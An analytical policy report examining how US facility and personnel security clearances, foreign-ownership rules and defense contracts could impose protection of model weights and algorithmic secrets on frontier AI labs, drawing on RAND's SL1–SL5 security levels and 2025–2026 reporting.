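# Security clearances and defense contracts as ways to impose security on frontier AI labs

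## What frontier labs have to protect and how security duties attach

A security clearance is a US government decision that a person or company may access classified information. A defense contract is an agreement to supply the Pentagon, often with terms on how the supplier must protect what it holds. The government designed both for weapons makers and engineering firms. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Clearances and contracts have mattered to these labs since 2025 because the labs have taken on classified and defense work. No general federal law sets how well they must protect their models, so clearances and contracts are among the few binding ways the government can impose security on them.

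### What a thief could take

A lab's most valuable files hold its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies them can run the model if they also have its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. The research organization RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of a lab's spending on computing power, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs and pay only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights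 run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice and block.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models, can be short enough to explain in a few sentences. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports lab researchers' claim that one expert could pass another a method worth a tenfold gain in training efficiency in a ten-minute conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

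Training data and evaluation results are lesser targets, but they still matter. RAND left training data outside its focus partly because labs scrape or buy much of it and so do not control it exclusively. Evaluation results record what a lab's models can do, including in tests of dangerous abilities. A spy could use them to learn which unreleased model is worth stealing and where its safeguards fail. Testing also leaves labs with unusual models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists versions without safeguards and versions tuned to bring out dangerous capabilities. Losing the weights of these versions could be worse than losing those of the product on sale.

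A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. According to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were distilling US frontier models. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that six firms were targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Securing the weights better does not prevent this, because the copying goes through the same interface that paying customers use.

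### Who would take it

Hackers who aren't spies can also break into labs. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas 2026) uses the episode to argue that a state could do far worse. Insiders already have access that a hacker would have to gain. They may act out of grievance, for money, or because an intelligence service has threatened their relatives. The theft cases that have reached American courts include one against a former Google engineer. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

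States can use both routes at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) sketches an operation in which hackers probe the network while case officers recruit staff, a logistics team tampers with hardware on its way to the data center, and specialists read a facility's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

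It is unclear whether a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Harris and Harris relay claims by lab insiders that foreign states were regularly stealing weights, but they give no case that an outsider could check. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

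### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field now use the security scale from RAND's report. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It also defines five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system should withstand. For each level, the table gives the resources RAND assumed an attacker would have for a single operation and a few of the measures in RAND's benchmark.

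| Level | Attacker it should stop | Assumed resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access | Insider threat program, interfaces that make copying weights hard |
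| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave weight storage |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for policy. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations could each run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year. A lab at SL3 is therefore exposed to a foreign intelligence service's routine operations as well as its rare, most expensive ones.

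RAND did not offer the benchmarks as a compliance regime, although the higher ones borrow partly from federal security standards. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND reflected this doubt by describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible with existing technology and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft of detailed requirements for AI data centers.

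### Where the labs stand

Public estimates of lab security are outsiders' judgments or leaks. The bleakest comes from Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, an AI security consultancy, who wrote in April 2025 that all the US frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They had spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and remove them unnoticed, and said both had gone unfixed for months. The sources are anonymous and the published text is heavily redacted, so readers can't check the central claim. That claim is also about whether spies are inside the labs, not how hard the weights are to steal, and Harris and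 Harris gave no rating on RAND's scale.

A month later, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 measures and that some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, and presented the estimate as her own impression from dealing with the companies.

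*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop, which include criminal groups, corporate spies and employees. The list includes state programs only where they use broad, untargeted techniques, so it leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically.

By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with partial progress on another, limiting outgoing data. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, while RAND's benchmark calls for enforcing it in hardware. The paper also listed recent lapses. In the most serious, in April 2026, an unauthorized group used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor.

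The newest estimate dates from December 4, 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same report, says that both were below SL3. These ratings are better evidence than an outsider's impression because someone evidently examined the companies, but they reached the public through unnamed people.

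These estimates come from different people using different methods, so they do not measure a trend, but over a year and a half they cluster around SL3, and none puts any lab as a whole at SL4. Attackers have improved in the meantime. RAND based the budgets of its five attackers on human labor, and AI now does some of that labor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. As a result, $1 million probably buys a more dangerous operation than it did when RAND drew up the scale.

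A lab that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind rivals that do not, so labs have a reason not to close the security gap on their own. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls this a market failure (IFP 2025). If that is right, labs will need a push from outside to reach SL4 or SL5.

### Three sources of duty and their triggers

A statute can bind every company that fits its description, even those that don't deal with the government. Congress could, for example, order anyone who trains a sufficiently capable model to meet SL4, but it has not done so. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, criticized the country for treating labs as commercial ventures when rival intelligence services already treat them as strategic sites, and proposed government-audited data centers and staff clearances for the riskiest models. Without a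 statute, labs' security commitments are mostly voluntary, and a company can change the policy it wrote. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and lists model weight security among their shared components.

Other security duties come with access to classified information. The main rulebook for contractors with such access is the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM). A lab without that access has no duties under the manual, however dangerous its models are.

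A contract binds the company that signs it, usually only for the systems and information its terms describe. Private customers also impose security through contracts. Harris and Harris found that security requirements in AI data centers typically came from obligations to the centers' users rather than from any common standard, which helps explain why protection varied so much from site to site.

A rule's trigger is the fact that makes it apply. The imagined statute would apply when a lab trains a powerful model. NISPOM applies when a company has access to classified information, and a contract clause applies when the company signs the contract. A lab can decline contracts and classified work and remain a frontier lab, but it could avoid the statute only by giving up powerful models.

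### One model, two copies

Suppose a lab trains a model on its own commercial computing cluster, sells access to the public, and then installs a copy with identical weights on a classified Pentagon network. That network is cut off from the internet, and only people with clearances may use the model there. The commercial copy stays on systems that serve customers online, and some of the lab's researchers, engineers and contractors can access it.

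RAND names five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access and installation at another organization. The Pentagon's copy falls under the last, while the other four settings remain on the commercial side. RAND counts an additional, less secure copy as a way around otherwise comprehensive security. A spy who wants the model can attack the lab's own servers if they are easier to breach than the Pentagon's. Spies would target the lab for its algorithmic secrets in any case, because its staff know them.

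Guarding the classified copy still protects the military's questions to the model, the answers it gets back and any secret data it adds, all of which exist only on the classified network. The strict rules on that network protect the weights only if they also cover the commercial copy. They would not have to cover the whole company. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, and that even SL5 restrictions would fall on small groups. Any clearance rule or contract clause should therefore be judged by whether it covers the commercial copy and the staff who can reach it, as well as the classified copy.

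## Facility clearances and foreign ownership rules

Before a lab's staff can work on the classified copy of a model, the lab normally needs a facility clearance. This is a finding that a company or part of one, rather than a building, is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level, with Top Secret the highest. The rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), at title 32, part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Five agencies can make the finding: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes it for the Pentagon and the many agencies that use the Pentagon's services.

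### From sponsor to inspection

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor it. A cleared defense software firm could therefore sponsor a lab whose model it wants to run on a secret network. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders must see classified information to compete. DCSA must then find that the company needs access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose and that giving it access is consistent with national security.

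DCSA also examines the company itself. It must exist under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful business conduct. It reports its foreign ties on a standard form and signs a security agreement with the Defense Department, in which it accepts the manual's rules. It must also appoint three officials, who with rare exceptions have to be US citizens:

- a senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the facility's operations
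- a facility security officer, who supervises the security measures
- a senior official for the insider threat program

One employee can fill more than one of these posts. Each official needs a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's.

These officials are among the company's key management personnel, a group that also includes anyone who holds a majority of the company's stock or has the authority to influence its management or its classified work. In a lab, the group would probably include the chief executive and the chair of the board. DCSA can require each of these people to get a clearance, or it can let the board exclude some of them by formal resolution. The resolution declares that the person will have no access to classified information and cannot harm the company's classified work. A chief scientist who is not a US citizen could stay in the job under such a resolution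 if DCSA accepted the declaration as true.

A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises, and its computers need authorization before they can process any. A lab whose staff do all their classified work at government sites could hold a Top Secret facility clearance and have no classified material in its own offices.

After granting the clearance, DCSA inspects the company at intervals it chooses. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced, and its inspectors may examine any area under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify in writing that the company has done so and has corrected any problems it found.

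The clearance has no fixed expiry date, but DCSA can terminate it when the company no longer needs access to classified information. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. DCSA can also revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. As a milder sanction, it can invalidate the clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees.

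### Foreign owners and the remedies for them

A lab with foreign investors also has to pass a test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). DCSA treats a company as being under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or damage a classified contract. A foreign interest can be a government, a foreign company or any person who is not a US citizen or national.

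Companies report foreign ties on Standard Form 328 and must update it when their answers change materially. If a company answers "yes" to any question, DCSA assesses the risk. It considers the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, that country's record of spying on the United States, and the sensitivity of the information the company would see. Loans, contracts and income from abroad can also create FOCI, which a company might address by repaying a loan, finding other customers or separating the unit that does classified work from the rest of the business.

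Where the problem is ownership, the remedies become stricter as the owner's power grows.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What the foreign owner gives up | Limits on the company's classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has no right to a board seat and too few votes to elect a director | Any access to classified information | None listed |
| Security control agreement | The owner does not control the company but has a right to board representation | Any unauthorized access to classified information; the board must include at least one cleared outside director | None |
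| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | A majority on the board, and unauthorized access to classified information | Top Secret and some other categories usually require a finding that access is consistent with national security |
| Proxy agreement | The government wants the owner's votes in American hands | Its voting rights, which pass to cleared US citizens whom the government approves | None |
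| Voting trust | The same | Its voting rights and legal title to its shares | None |

Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner can still benefit financially from its shares and may keep a veto over a few decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the company. The proxy holders or trustees join the board and, apart from those decisions, act independently of the owner. They must be US citizens who live in the country and have had no earlier involvement with the company or the owner.

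A company seeking its first clearance cannot get access until it has dealt with FOCI to DCSA's satisfaction. A company that already holds a clearance can usually keep it while negotiating in good faith, provided there is no sign that classified information is at risk.

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund buys 15 percent of a frontier lab's voting shares but has no board seat or power to elect a director. A board resolution may be enough to satisfy the foreign ownership rules. In it, the board would name the fund, describe its shares and certify that the fund can be denied access to all classified information the lab holds. The board would also certify every year that the arrangement still worked. The fund would keep its shares and votes, although DCSA could ask for further measures because the investor is a government.

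If the fund negotiated the right to a board seat, the lab would probably need a security control agreement, even if the fund left the seat empty, because the test is whether the fund has the right to be represented. The lab would appoint a cleared outside director and set up a permanent government security committee of the board. The committee would include that director and the company officers on the board who hold clearances, but normally not the fund's director. Its chair would report to DCSA each year on the lab's compliance.

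DCSA could also require a plan to separate the lab's networks from the fund's. If a company the fund owned supplied the lab with data centers, DCSA could require another plan to govern that relationship. Network separation is meant to keep classified information from the fund, but it might also protect the commercial copy by closing one of the fund's routes to the lab's servers. The security control agreement would still let the fund's director attend ordinary board meetings and hear about unreleased models or new training methods, so the fund could learn algorithmic secrets even if the lab followed every FOCI rule.

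The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also review foreign investments themselves, including some that give the investor no control. Its review runs in parallel with DCSA's FOCI review and can cover deals involving companies that have no clearance.

### Section 847 and unclassified contracts

Review for foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) has historically applied only to companies with facility clearances (Friedman, Nagel and colleagues, *Got It Covered?*, 2026). Section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020 extends it to some unclassified defense work. In May 2024, the Pentagon issued an internal instruction on how to apply the section. Two years later, it proposed the rule that would bind contractors (*Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*, Federal Register, 2026).

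The Pentagon's proposed rule on foreign ownership covers awards of more than $5 million. According to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026), a contractor would have to disclose its foreign ties and beneficial owners before the award, carry out any remedies the Pentagon required and keep its disclosures current. Subcontractors at every tier would have the same duties. *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026) puts the number of companies affected at up to 37,740, which the law firm Pillsbury calls a nearly 20-fold expansion.

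This trigger could apply to labs that never touch classified information, since signing a large enough contract would be sufficient. But the proposal exempts commercial products and services, and a lab that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells the public has a good argument that its product is commercial. The Pentagon can override the exemption for a particular contract on grounds that include a risk to national security or a possible compromise of "sensitive data, systems, or processes" (quoted by the law firm Venable, 2026). An official could plausibly apply those grounds to a frontier model that handles Pentagon data, but would have to make a specific determination.

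Even then, the review would examine who owns the lab but would not test its servers. Skadden's *Declassified* (2024) reports that under the 2024 instruction, DCSA has 25 working days to assess a company and recommend remedies, and the contractor has 90 days from the award or the start of work to put them in place. Venable notes that the proposal omits the part of Section 847 that would require officials to consider FOCI when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract.

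The proposal is not yet binding. The Pentagon received 36 public comments by the July 6, 2026 deadline and must review them before it issues a final rule, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*.

### The Energy Department's parallel system

The Energy Department runs its own version of these rules because the Atomic Energy Act gives its secretary authority over nuclear secrets. Its order *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) covers facility clearances and FOCI decisions for the department's contractors, which its own security offices oversee instead of DCSA. Contracting officers must write the order's requirements into any contract that involves security activities or access to national security assets, and contractors must pass them on to affected subcontractors. The department can impose civil penalties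 for security violations involving classified information. A lab that already holds a Pentagon clearance should not have to repeat the whole process, since agencies are supposed to accept one another's final decisions.

Labs may come under this system when they test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The central legal category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whether or not it came from the government, except data the government has removed from the category. Anthropic said in its 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon that it had worked with the Energy Department in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, and that no frontier lab had done so before. The department's rules would protect the secrets in such a test but would not normally apply to the servers on which the lab runs the same model for its customers.

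### Which labs hold clearances

Anthropic's status is the best documented because the company sued the Pentagon and the court described Anthropic's clearance. DCSA granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Much of Anthropic's classified work has still gone through partners. US intelligence and defense agencies began using its Claude models in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, an earlier decision in the same case. Fortune (2026) traces the arrangement to a deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the infrastructure. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers,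 through partner platforms.

OpenAI has disclosed less. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI operating the safety systems. It promises that cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be involved, but it does not mention a facility clearance. The staff clearances suggest but do not prove that the company has one. A contractor can give its employees classified access only up to the level of its own clearance, but an agency can also grant a person access outside the contractor program.

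xAI has a deal to run its Grok chatbot on the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Neither xAI nor Google appears to have stated publicly whether its AI developers work under a facility clearance. One reason for the silence may be that the manual forbids companies to use a clearance in advertising.

Reports that a firm has been "cleared" may also refer to permission to install its product on a classified network, which does not establish that the firm itself may see classified information. Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks* (2026), for example, covers agreements to put tools from companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX on such networks.

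### What must be cleared for the classified copy

The lab with one model and two copies needs a facility clearance at the right level before its engineers can work on the classified copy. Those engineers need personnel clearances, as do the three security officials and any key managers whom DCSA does not allow the board to exclude. To run the classified copy on its own premises, the lab also needs approval for the storage area and the computers.

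A lab can avoid much of this by handing its model to a cleared partner. The court found that Anthropic's only role in deploying models on Pentagon systems is to provide the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it enters use. A lab that only supplied its model in this way might never gain access to classified information, and so might never trigger NISPOM's requirements. A prime contractor must hold a facility clearance even if only its subcontractors see classified information, but a lab that supplies an unclassified model to a cleared prime contractor may not need one.

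The commercial copy of a model normally stays outside the rules for classified information because its weights are not classified. Information becomes classified when an authorized official classifies it or when someone creates new material from classified information. The lab trained its model on unclassified data for its own business, and installing a copy on a secret network does not change the status of the original. If the lab trained a version on classified data, it would probably have to protect that version as classified, because the weights could contain some of that data in a new form.

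The manual's rules on hacking also treat classified and unclassified systems differently. A cleared defense contractor must immediately report a cyber incident on a system approved for classified Pentagon work. For its unclassified systems, it reports whatever its contracts require. Pentagon investigators can ask for access to the company's equipment, but the company has to provide it only for determining whether intruders took information created by or for the department. If intruders stole only the weights of the commercial copy of a model, the investigators might find that they had taken no such information.

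### Whether a clearance changes the whole company

A clearance could also improve a lab's commercial security, because the people who run a cleared lab also run its commercial business. The senior management official must keep up with the facility's classified operations, take account of classified threat reports and remain personally accountable for the facility. An executive who has read how a foreign intelligence service breaks into technology companies may well spend more on protecting the commercial servers. But the manual requires that official to protect only classified information, so any wider improvement would depend on the executive's own judgment.

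A cleared company must promptly tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, and must send DCSA a copy of the report. The manual does not limit this duty to classified information, so a cleared lab that suspected an employee of copying its commercial weights for a foreign government would almost certainly have to report it. The duty is useful for catching spies, but it takes effect only after someone has noticed something. The manual would not require the lab to install the access logs or transfer limits that might reveal the copying.

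DCSA could also use its discretion more aggressively. A company can hold a clearance only if DCSA judges that it does not pose an "unacceptable risk to national security interests." DCSA could conclude that a lab whose most capable model is easy to steal poses such a risk, and refuse to clear it until it reached SL4. The wording seems broad enough to allow this, but the program exists to protect classified information, and the manual also warns against unnecessary requirements that burden industry. There is no public sign that DCSA has made such a demand of a lab.

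A lab could also limit the effect by placing its government work in a subsidiary. DCSA assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. If it does not, the servers that hold the models and the people who train the models can remain in the uncleared parent.

The government's leverage also lasts only as long as the lab has classified customers. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. A court ruled against the government in August. If the ban had stood, Anthropic might no longer have needed classified access, and DCSA could then have terminated its clearance. Anthropic's duty to report espionage to the FBI would have ended with the clearance, even though its commercial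 models would have been just as attractive to spies.

Anthropic is also the best available test of whether a clearance improves security across a company. It passed 18 months of vetting for Top Secret access, yet the security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 placed it at or below SL3. Nobody outside the company can rule out that it would have been less secure without the clearance. But its case shows that a lab can satisfy the government's rules for Top Secret access without bringing its commercial systems up to SL4.

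## Personnel clearances and continuous vetting

The lab needs a facility clearance, and each employee who will see classified information needs a personnel clearance. Under the NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government must find the employee eligible at the right level, and the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The employee must also need the specific information for the job, a requirement known as need-to-know. An engineer cleared to maintain the classified copy of a model would not automatically be allowed to read the intelligence reports that analysts feed into it.

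### From the questionnaire to the decision

The company starts the process by deciding that an employee must see classified information to carry out a classified contract. It can request an investigation before a new hire's first day if the job offer and the candidate's acceptance are both in writing.

The employee fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire that covers foreign contacts, travel, finances, drug use and arrests, among other things. The company's facility security officer, or a colleague chosen for the task, checks that the form is complete but may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else.

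Investigators then check records, by computer where possible, and conduct interviews if the case requires them. Access up to Secret requires one level of investigation, and access to Top Secret or sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra controls, requires a deeper one. Most agencies do not require a polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do, according to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, a RAND guide for applicants (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026).

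The investigators pass their findings to an adjudicator, who decides whether the person is eligible. In the meantime, DCSA can grant a US citizen temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, if nothing adverse has come up.

### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators in every agency apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent Directive 4, 2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States (A), foreign influence (B), foreign preference (C), sexual behavior (D), personal conduct (E), financial considerations (F), alcohol consumption (G), drug involvement and substance misuse (H), psychological conditions (I), criminal conduct (J), handling protected information (K), outside activities (L) and use of information technology (M).

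Each guideline describes a concern, then lists facts that could raise it and facts that could ease it. The adjudicator weighs them in light of the person's whole life, including how serious and recent any misconduct was and whether it is likely to recur. One serious problem can justify a denial, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

Foreign influence is probably the guideline that matters most to AI researchers, many of whom have family or former colleagues abroad. Adjudicators ask whether those ties could expose the applicant to pressure, or create a conflict between protecting information or technology and helping someone overseas. They also consider the country involved, especially whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. An engineer whose parents live in such a country would face harder questions than one with parents in Canada, but could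 still qualify by showing deep, long-standing ties to the United States. Walsh and colleagues note that no country is blacklisted. Dual citizenship is not disqualifying in itself, although hiding a foreign passport could be.

The guideline on outside activities covers paid or unpaid work that conflicts with a person's security duties, such as work for a foreign government or company. A researcher who advises a foreign startup or holds a part-time post at a foreign university would have to disclose the role and might have to give it up.

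Under the personal conduct guideline, adjudicators can count the release of an employer's proprietary information against an applicant, so a researcher who leaked a former employer's training methods could be denied a clearance even though the methods were never classified. Unexplained wealth is a concern under the financial guideline, but an engineer who became rich from company stock can address it by showing that the income was legal.

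Marijuana remains illegal under federal law even where a state allows it. Current use is generally incompatible with a clearance, though past use is not necessarily disqualifying. LawAI, a legal research organization, warns in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage AI experts, especially in Silicon Valley.

### Denials and appeals

A contractor's employee who faces denial or revocation of a clearance can contest it under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). The government must first send a statement of reasons. The employee can reply in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, the employee can have a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, with some exceptions, such as to protect confidential informants. The losing side can take the judge's decision to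 an appeal board.

This can take a long time. In one case described in the *Appeal Board Decision* of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), the Pentagon issued its statement of reasons in May 2025 and the judge ruled against the applicant in February 2026, before the appeal. DOHA has traditionally heard contractors' cases. DCSA had also begun to run hearings, but a Pentagon legal opinion ended this in June 2026. The opinion found that DCSA could not conduct the hearings because it also conducts the investigations (ClearanceJobs, *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program*, 2026).

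These rights do not apply when someone loses a clearance because the job no longer requires one. A lab could therefore move an engineer off its classified project, and the engineer would have no right to a hearing about the lost access.

### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people once every several years, so it might not learn of an arrest or a large debt until long afterwards. It now relies on continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' staff, who must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

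ODNI (2020), the office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists seven categories of data that the automated checks cover:

- eligibility for a clearance
- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit reports
- commercial public records

A match in one of these sources produces an alert. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency first decides whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether to help the person resolve the problem or to suspend or revoke the clearance. The company must also report adverse information about its cleared employees, which helps cover events that no database records.

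*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 industry employees were enrolled in continuous vetting by September 2026, roughly a quarter of all enrollees. Most alerts turn out to be minor. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in three months and rated 92 percent of them low risk and 2 percent high risk. Its reviews took 13 days on average. But an industry representative complained that unresolved alerts at DCSA had kept some cleared employees from moving to new jobs or programs.

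None of the seven categories covers what people do on their employer's computers. If a cleared engineer copied a model's weights to a private server, continuous vetting would probably miss it unless the engineer also left evidence that the categories do cover, such as a suspicious payment. The lab would need its own monitoring to detect the copying itself.

Continuous vetting is the central part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of all federal personnel vetting that began in 2018. The latest official assessment is the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform. It covers April to June 2026. The council tracks a population that includes people in jobs without classified access, and found that 78 percent of that population was enrolled. It aims to enroll everyone by September 2028.

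The council rated progress on managing risk "poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late, and rated progress on its other three goals "fair." In April the FBI became the first agency approved to conduct investigations under the reform's new standards, and the other agencies are due to do so by September 2027. DCSA has begun to replace the old questionnaire, but the government collected only about 300 of the new forms in the quarter.

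### How long a clearance takes

The council reports average times by risk level. Secret clearances fall under moderate risk and Top Secret clearances under high risk, but each level also includes other kinds of vetting.

| Measure | Moderate risk, including Secret | High risk, including Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Investigation, fastest 90 percent, April to June 2026 | 49 days | 67 days |
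| Whole process, fastest 90 percent, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

A lab that needs a Top Secret clearance for an engineer can expect to wait about five months, or longer if the case is among the slowest tenth. LawAI puts the wait at six months to over a year for Top Secret clearances that include sensitive compartmented information.

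These figures are inexact. The main report gives 49 and 67 days for investigations, but the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 40 and 60, apparently for the same quarter and the same fastest 90 percent. Older data are less reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures it checked from seven agencies were inaccurate. Much of the data that Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward.

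Clearance waits have shortened over the past year, but they may lengthen again. Pending investigations into continuous vetting alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter, and DCSA has to handle them alongside new applicants. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, a government and industry advisory committee, an industry member also complained that adjudication was getting slower (NISPPAC 2026).

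### The need for access and US citizenship

A lab cannot clear its whole staff as a precaution. NISPOM requires companies to limit clearance requests to the minimum number of employees they need to work efficiently, and forbids building a "cache of cleared employees." Companies can request a clearance only for access to classified information under a contract. Access to commercial model weights does not qualify, even if their theft would do more damage than the loss of many classified documents.

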